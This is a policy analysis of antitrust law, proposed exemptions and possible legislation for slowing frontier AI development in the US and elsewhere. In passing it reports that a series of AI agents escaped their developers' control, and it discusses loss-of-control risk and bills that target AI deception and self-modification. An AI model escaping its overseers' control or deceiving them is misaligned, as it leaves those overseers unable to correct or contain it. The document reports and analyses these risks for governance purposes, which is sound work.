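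Joint safety research has a good chance of meeting these conditions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes an EU regulation stating that joint research can be expected to benefit consumers through better products and quicker launches. That reasoning works against a pause, which would deliberately delay launches.

Two European Commission decisions suggest which agreements to slow AI development might be lawful. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models, partly because society would benefit from lower pollution. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.) The washing-machine agreement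 set a minimum standard, while the carmakers' agreement held back better technology. A promise not to release AI models that fail a safety test looks more like the washing-machine agreement, but a cap on research looks more like the carmakers' agreement, even though its purpose would be to make AI safer.

### Four possible agreements

**Sharing safety findings** is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and companies can warn one another about accidents and security flaws. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find benefits. The legal risk grows if researchers also discuss prices, release dates or plans for unreleased models, since rivals could use this information to compete less.

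The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of antitrust concerns, members had been careful even in discussing how to detect Chinese developers' distillation of American models and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* treats this as evidence that the law deters useful cooperation, though the testimony comes from an industry that would benefit from looser rules.

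**A common testing standard** is usually lawful if companies adopt it voluntarily and decide for themselves what to do with the results. But companies can use a safety standard to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. A plastic-conduit maker sued and won in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. An AI test that only the richest developers could afford would be open to a similar legal challenge.

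A standard becomes legally riskier when it requires companies to stop work. Felstead compared the legal risk of the versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing. Voluntary pauses carry little risk because they involve no agreement. A shared auditor is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still halts another's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk.

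A joint cap on training runs would be such an agreement. Its defenders could reasonably argue that the rule of reason should apply because a training run is not a product, companies would still compete on price and methods, and courts should not condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without examining it. Even under that rule, the companies would still have to overcome the engineers' case.

Felstead points out that features such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause work but also help prove that a cartel exists. A vaguer agreement would be legally safer but less likely to hold.

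Even public promises could create legal risk. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. If all of them said this and then paused, customers could argue that the statements were an offer and acceptance. The companies could reply that each had decided independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own to support a claim of conspiracy.

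**Agreements on pay or hiring** are the hardest to defend. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled without a fine and agreed to stop. About 64,000 employees then sued the same companies and Lucasfilm, and won settlements of $20 million and $415 million, or about $6,800 per employee before legal fees. The judge had rejected an earlier offer of $324.5 million as too low.

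AI researchers could claim far more. If an agreement cost 5,000 of them $200,000 each, their combined loss would be $1 billion, which US antitrust law would triple to $3 billion. Since 2016, the Justice Department has also treated stand-alone agreements on pay and hiring as possible crimes. It lost several trials over hiring agreements, but in 2025 it won its first jury conviction for wage fixing, in a case about home-care nurses in Las Vegas. The European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in 2025 for a cartel that included a promise not to poach each other's staff.

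A narrow hiring restriction can be lawful if it is necessary for a legitimate joint project. Two developers that lent staff to a shared safety laboratory could probably agree not to recruit each other's employees while the project lasted. A general ban on hiring AI researchers, meant to keep them from speeding up a rival's work, would be much harder to justify.

### Lawful ways to coordinate

US antitrust law protects genuine lobbying, so competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that would slow them all. The July letter was therefore much less legally risky than a private agreement with the same aim would have been. Companies that want to coordinate before a law exists have several other options, which protect them to different degrees.

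| Route | Who must act | Protection from federal enforcement | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Some, if companies stay within it | None that binds a court |
| Review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | Some, for the plan described | None that binds a court |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | President and Attorney General | A defence, if companies follow the agreement | A defence, if companies follow the agreement |
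| Statutory exemption | Congress | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
| Government mandate | Congress, or a regulator with the necessary powers | Companies obey the law and need no agreement | Companies obey the law and need no agreement |

Guidance would be the quickest to provide. The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in late 2024. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several groups urged the agencies to cover AI safety in it. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a specific plan. But according to Just Security, these responses often take months, so an answer about one model might arrive after its successor has been released.

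The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors. The president must find a possible threat to national defence, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using the Act to reduce production would be more unusual, and Trump has shown little interest in limiting AI development.

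Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at a specified capability threshold, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. A state government can also protect companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy that limits competition and actively supervises the result. The Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme to restrict raisin sales on similar grounds in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). The pacing framework that New York legislators called for in September could rely on this doctrine, but the protection would probably fail if the companies, rather than state officials, controlled its terms.

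### What the proposed exemption would allow

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information about certain AI risks or help each other reduce them. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI development, training or release, provided the companies first notified the Justice Department of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

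The listed risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious damage to critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states and the loss of human control. The list also covers AI that improves itself, if doing so creates a substantial risk of one of those outcomes. An agreement to limit automated AI research could therefore qualify, but an agreement to give workers more time to adapt to AI would not.

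Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. That could be difficult for a market leader, since a pause might also preserve its lead. A plaintiff would use any internal emails about the commercial advantages as evidence. Even with this exemption, company lawyers might hesitate to approve a long pause.

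Companies would need to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not know what the companies had agreed to. The text does not mention pay or hiring, and a no-poach pact would not fit well under a provision about limiting AI.

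An earlier version, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), drafted in June, gave the government more control. It required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill replaced that power with narrower grounds for an injunction and left out the FTC, which made the exemption more dependable for companies but easier to abuse.

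### The dispute in 2026

Supporters also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. The separate bill had some industry support. In a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), a Google executive welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and developing standards, but did not mention joint delays.

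The September pledges turned a technical proposal into a public dispute. Amodei asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could break the law. Altman promised not to wait for Congress, as *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 15 September. His promise is compatible with OpenAI's question because a company needs no exemption to slow down on its own.

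On the same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". He argued that new rules could make it harder for challengers to enter the market, while an exemption would let the existing companies stop competing with each other. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. But he leads one of the two agencies that would write any guidance, so his opinion matters even without a formal decision.

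AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that plaintiffs had sued the four companies, accusing them of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that subscribers lost something. Executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement. Still, the suit came only nine days after Amodei's essay, and that timing supports the argument that reassurance from federal agencies would not be enough.

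The White House Accord at the end of September left the signatories' regular meetings open to antitrust challenge, because the president's encouragement does not create an exemption. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. Meetings about testing standards are probably lawful, but discussing release dates at them would be risky.

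By early October, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is anything that protects a company from competitors. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

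The Senate and House versions of the Schiff–Banks bill went to their chambers' Judiciary committees in July, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still discussing an exemption as a proposal and calling for guidance from the agencies.

### Whether an exemption is needed

Many of those experts think existing law is adequate. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance could be useful. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. The Chamber, a business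 lobby, published selected answers without a vote count, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

Supporters of an exemption reply that companies cannot rely on the flexibility of the rule of reason if they don't know whether a court will apply it. The rule would not apply if a judge treated a pause as an output restriction. One of the Chamber's own respondents argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition at all. Guidance could clarify when the agencies would sue, but it could not stop customers or states from suing.

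Supporters' favourite precedent is cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. Just Security argues that AI needs the same two steps, but faster, since 20 months passed between them. The precedent is strong for sharing safety findings but much weaker for coordinated delays, because the 2015 law did not authorise competitors to hold back their products.

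Just Security gives two examples of delays that might help. Several developers might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine their models before release, but each could fear losing sales if it did so alone. Companies might also want to restrict new models to trusted customers for a time, to make distillation harder. If one company released a comparable model to everyone, Chinese developers could distill that one instead. In both cases, companies would need to coordinate a limit on supply, so permission to share information would not be enough.

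It is uncertain how much antitrust law keeps companies from cooperating. The Just Security article calls it a central factor but acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also prevent cooperation. The article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Much of the other evidence is employees' private remarks about what their lawyers say. Companies that don't want to slow down also have a reason to exaggerate the legal risk, since it gives them an excuse.

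An exemption would help settle the matter, because companies that still failed to agree could no longer blame the law. But if critics are right about the companies' motives, it could do customers a lot of harm before anyone stopped it. Felstead opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. One respondent to the Chamber would have the government regulate frontier AI in advance instead of relying on private agreements, arguing that the major developers have already proved they lack the incentives to protect the public.

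## What new legislation would have to define and authorise

If a law required every frontier developer to slow down, the companies would not need to make an agreement among themselves, which antitrust law might forbid. Neither the United States nor the European Union has passed such a law. The EU, California and New York regulate frontier AI, but mostly by requiring developers to disclose information and manage the risks of models they release. A developer can comply with all of these laws and still train new models as fast as its data centres allow.

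### How far existing law reaches

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

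These powers depend on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale or into service, so a company could use a new model in its own laboratory for months without offering it to Europeans. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to limiting development. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does in its safety framework.

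California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, which gives officials some information about systems that nobody outside the company has tried. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and the state cannot order a developer to stop.

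New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this prohibition and left a law about disclosure. California's legislature had gone further still in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

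In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation.

### What the US government did without an AI law

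In June 2026 the US government took two models off the market without a statute written for AI. Early that month President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

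The Commerce Department then relied on export law. On 12 June it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A company that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to switch the model off for everyone to obey such a ban.

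By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that the policy extended beyond Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Developers and the public therefore have no published standard for judging a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports a government power to block unsafe releases but calls this version "arbitrary" and suggests that officials may have been punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude.

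These events show that an administration willing to stretch its powers can stop a release within a day. Stopping development is harder, because an American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. Export controls could hamper development indirectly by barring a company's foreign researchers from working with a controlled model, and chip controls can slow developers abroad. An order to stop training would stretch export law much further. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

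The Defense Production Act, which Congress must renew periodically, offers a somewhat better basis. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a requirement that Trump revoked in 2025. The Act also lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. A future president could try to use that power to reserve data centres for outside customers, which would leave less compute for training. Developers would argue that Congress passed the Act to increase production. The courts have never ruled on a use like this one.

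| Law or power | What it mainly requires | Can it block a release? | Can it limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Yes, within the EU | No, apart from promises in a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports | No | No |
| US export controls | Permission to export chips or technology | Yes, as in June 2026 | Indirectly, through chips sold abroad and foreign staff |
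| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence needs | Untested | Untested |

### What the law would limit

A slowdown law could limit compute, the capabilities of models, or the use of AI in research. Compute is the easiest to write into a statute because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data takes about 10²⁵ operations to train. But compute is a poor measure of danger, and any fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve.

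Capabilities are closer to what people fear, but developers can only measure them once they have at least partly trained the model. A rule based on capabilities can therefore stop a developer from training a model further, using it or selling it, but cannot easily stop the developer from starting to train it unless the law requires a forecast of its capabilities.

Amodei's June proposal combines the two. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, as aircraft do before they carry passengers. The testers would assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the release. Compute is a sensible first filter because it is easy to check and would be used only to determine which models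 need expensive tests.

But Amodei's June proposal controls the release of models, and companies can use a model for automated research before releasing it. A developer whose model failed the test could still use it internally to build a successor. Amodei's November call for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement would therefore require a power that the June proposal does not include.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would regulate AI development directly, with a pause covering systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. Companies would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's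 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Act would also ban superintelligence permanently.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence while drafting the bill. The summary they published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By Stan's account, the text they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that only matches a typical professional at most office work could therefore be illegal under the summary but legal under the bill.

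An older Senate bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is closer to Amodei's approach. It applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to CongressDocket, and would bar developers from deploying them unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes, so a developer could not avoid testing by giving the model away.

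| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's June proposal | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ operations for the pause; capabilities for the ban | A compute threshold, then test results | 10²⁶ operations |
| What it restricts | Development and deployment | Release | Release |
| Who decides | A new cabinet department | The government, using third-party tests | A federal testing programme |
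| Main penalty | Prison; forced dissolution | A blocked or reversed release | Fines of at least $1 million a day |

### Hard cases for the definitions

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, one-fourteenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. If a much larger model wrote the best part of the training data, the small model could be far more capable than expected from its own training compute.

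A drafter could count the operations that the larger model used to write the data, as the AI Act's introductory recitals do, but the total may still fall below the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters uses roughly two trillion operations to write one token, so a trillion tokens would add 2 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to only about a quarter of the threshold. The drafter could instead count all the compute used to train the larger model, but then every small model that learned from a frontier model would need a licence, even one that runs on a phone.

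New York's legislators tried a compromise in 2025. Their version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. This would have exempted students and hobbyists, but as chips get cheaper, developers could do more distillation without exceeding $5 million. A lower compute threshold for small models, followed by a capability test, would probably stay effective for longer.

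Capability definitions also have hard cases, including several among the "precursor" traits in Sanders and Casar's bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. Roll Call's examples include the capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. A chatbot that bluffs in poker deceives a human, and a coding agent that edits its own settings file modifies its functions. A narrower trait, such as deceiving operators about the system's own actions, would not cover the poker chatbot.

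Another trait the bill lists is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's use in research accounted for most of the increase. If so, progress was at least a third faster than it would have been without AI. People could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Reason points out that the word may not matter, because the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill would outlaw products that millions of people already use.

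A narrower definition, in which "automate" meant carrying out the whole research process without people, might not cover any model until most of the acceleration had already happened. To be useful, the rule has to cover partial automation, which includes ordinary coding assistants.

Casar wants to try again with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract Republican support in the next Congress. Its drafters would have to start nearly from scratch, because the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. They could require a person to approve every step in which AI changes AI, but an employee could satisfy that rule by clicking "approve" a thousand times a day. They could limit how much AI speeds up research, but someone would have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without it. Or they could cap the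 ratio of agents' running time to people's working hours, but running time is a poor measure of useful work.

Rules about inputs look more practical. A company can log what share of its compute goes to improving models and the age of the models that assist its researchers. The AI Futures Project has suggested that developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Compliance would depend on a model's age, so nobody would have to decide what counts as self-improvement. The rule would hold back some harmless work, and the law would still have to define AI research, but a company and an inspector could usually agree on whether the company had complied.

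### Who decides, and what inspectors may see

A cabinet department answers to the president, who could prolong the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill by leaving the department's posts empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and issuing lenient rules. The law might therefore have very different effects under Trump than under a president Sanders approved of.

Amodei would leave the testing to either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He would limit the power to block a release to his four risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. The June withdrawals make his request for safeguards easy to understand. If the testers are private, developers may hire whichever one is most lenient. A statute could prevent this by letting the agency assign testers and collect the fees.

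Inspectors who enforce a rule on releasing models need access to the finished model and its test results. To enforce a limit on development, they also need to see training plans, records of how the company divides its compute, and the models it uses internally. After a series of AI agents escaped their developers' control, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious incidents and "greater visibility into internal deployments". He said companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient.

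The US Constitution restricts surprise inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. It made an exception for mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), partly because mining was dangerous and Congress had required regular inspections under a set programme. A detailed inspection scheme in the statute would help AI regulators argue for the same exception, and a quick procedure for obtaining warrants would let inspections go ahead if the courts rejected that argument.

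Developers will also worry about having their trade secrets disclosed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals data after promising confidentiality. A slowdown law should therefore specify in advance who may see training methods and what inspectors may publish.

### Penalties

S. 2938 would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki, so a developer that released a model six weeks too early would owe at least $42 million. That is about 1 percent of the roughly $4 billion in revenue that a six-week delay could cost a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The minimum fine would deter almost nobody who had a product ready to sell. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would come to about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate,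 which a board would take much more seriously.

Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forced dissolution. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Someone acts recklessly by knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and anyone who trains a frontier model knows that it may have unexpected abilities. A researcher could do everything the department asked and still discover a forbidden trait at the end of a training run. The law would be fairer, and developers would be more honest, if people who promptly reported such a discovery and secured the model were protected from prosecution.

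### How a limit would change or end

If the new department took as long to set up as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did, the bill's pause would last about two and a half years. Congress created that bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. Sanders and Casar could shorten the wait by letting an existing agency issue temporary rules.

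The data-centre moratorium that Sanders (2026) proposed in March would last until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from AI. Elected politicians would therefore decide when to end it. But if they passed a modest statute about chatbots, there could be a lawsuit over whether it was protective enough to lift the moratorium.

The legislation would also need a way to update its thresholds. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. This would protect companies from a sudden change by one official. But if changing a threshold takes a vote in both chambers, it may stay the same through several generations of models.

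LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes making the government's own use of AI in sensitive work, such as criminal investigations, illegal by default. The president would submit a detailed plan for each system, and Congress could permit its use by passing an ordinary law, with an expiry date if the risks were high. Testing and development would not need this approval. Applying the same procedure to private training runs would give a slowdown great democratic legitimacy, but Congress could hardly vote on every model. The procedure might suit a single decision, such as whether to permit fully automated AI research.

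### Constitutional limits

Developers would probably challenge a slowdown law under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that computer code can count as speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. A cap on training runs fits this reasoning well, since it would restrict the operation of computers based on what the resulting model could do.

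A developer could argue that chatbots produce speech, and that limiting their training is like limiting a newspaper's supply of ink. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The comparison is weak if the law covers every large model regardless of its output, but stronger if the law singles out models for the content of their output. A ban on AI that can deceive would therefore be easier to challenge than a compute threshold.

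Stopping researchers from publishing would be much harder to defend, because courts almost never allow the government to forbid publication in advance. A federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A slowdown law could avoid most of this difficulty by restricting large-scale use of a training method while leaving researchers free to write about it.

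The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Given the size of Anthropic's spending commitments alone, a duty to compensate every company for lost business could make a halt unaffordable. The precedents favour the government. During the Second World War, it ordered gold mines to close so that miners could do more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners were not owed compensation, because the government had not taken over the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. AI developers would be better off than the mine owners were, since their data centres could continue to serve customers.

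The government would probably have to pay if it seized chips for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it had to compensate farmers for raisins it required them to hand over. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay for destroying a dangerous model, which matters because Sanders and Casar want their agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to nearby apple orchards, and the state did not have to pay for the trees. But Virginia could show that the trees carried the disease, while a regulator might have only disputed test results as evidence that a model was dangerous.

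Congress also has to decide how much to leave to the agency. It may delegate if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a lenient test that the Supreme Court applied again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Court is less lenient when an agency claims sweeping power based on vague wording. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and a halt to frontier AI would surely qualify. A statute should therefore state plainly that the agency may stop training, name the dangers that justify doing so, and let the agency set the exact thresholds by rule. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is weak guidance by this standard. Because the penalties include prison, a defendant could also argue that nobody can tell what the phrase forbids.

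### Whether a clumsy law would still help

Katja Grace argues that rules do not have to be well designed to slow an activity. Permits, reviews and lawsuits take time even when the officials understand little about AI. If delay itself is valuable, legislators do not need to wait for a perfect definition.

The usual reply is that clumsy rules most slow careful developers, who obey the spirit of a rule as well as the letter while others look for gaps. Suppose a careful company is two months ahead of a careless rival, and a new rule delays the careful company by three months and the rival not at all. Grace is right that the rule slowed AI, because the next frontier model arrives two months later, but the careless company is now the one that builds it.

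How bad that is depends on how much the two companies differ in how careful they are. If they are about equally careful, the two months are a gain, but if the leader would have spent its lead on safety, the public might be worse off. A law can reduce the problem by imposing the same delay on everyone, for instance through a fixed waiting period or a cap on compute. Both leave less room for interpretation than a duty to act "reasonably".

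A broad ban on dangerous traits could also discourage developers from testing for them. If possessing a model that can deceive people is a crime, a company that never tests for deception has a better defence than one that tests and finds it. Combining the ban with mandatory testing by outsiders, which Amodei proposes, would remove this advantage because every developer would get the same tests.

### What needs a new law, and how fast one could pass

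Without new legislation, the executive branch can publish its secret framework, tighten chip export controls, refuse to buy from developers that reject outside testing, and probably demand reports on large training runs again. The events of June suggest that it can also stop a release, though a court might disagree. The main obstacle to these steps is a lack of political will.

The United States would need new legislation to create a dependable power to halt or limit training inside the country, criminal penalties, regular compulsory inspections and a new department. European governments would have to amend the AI Act to reach models that developers never put on the market. A proposed ban on superintelligence in Britain would take an act of Parliament, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that there was a bill for such a ban.

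Legislation of this kind usually takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. California was quicker, passing SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, but only by removing the earlier bill's most demanding provisions. In Congress, S. 2938 has not reached a floor debate, according to LegisLetter. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a broader proposal with a title on frontier AI, was still a discussion draft in June. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the September bill as unlikely to pass a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

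Amodei fears that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the time it takes Congress to pass a law. Congress can act quickly when most members agree that there is an emergency. In March 2020, it passed a $2 trillion relief package about two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19. But by the time most members agree that AI is an emergency, it may be too late to work out careful definitions.

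Congress could prepare by passing a standby law now. It would define the regulated training runs, give inspectors their powers and fund a small staff, but the limits on training would apply only after a specified event, such as a failed test for loss of control or a vote of both chambers. The limits could expire after 90 days unless Congress renewed them. Politicians who disagree about whether AI should slow down today could still vote for such a law, much as people with the same disagreement could sign the July letter. Congress would have to settle in advance who decides whether the event has happened, because developers would dispute the decision once billions of dollars depended on it.

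## Agreements between the United States, China and other countries

Congress cannot stop developers in China from training larger models, so opponents of a slowdown argue that American restraint would give China the lead in AI. President Trump wanted the United States to stay ahead and was therefore wary of further guardrails when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

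The argument that competition with China should keep the United States from slowing AI development has three premises: China would continue, it could then catch up, and staying ahead is worth the risk of going fast. If any of them is false, the argument fails.

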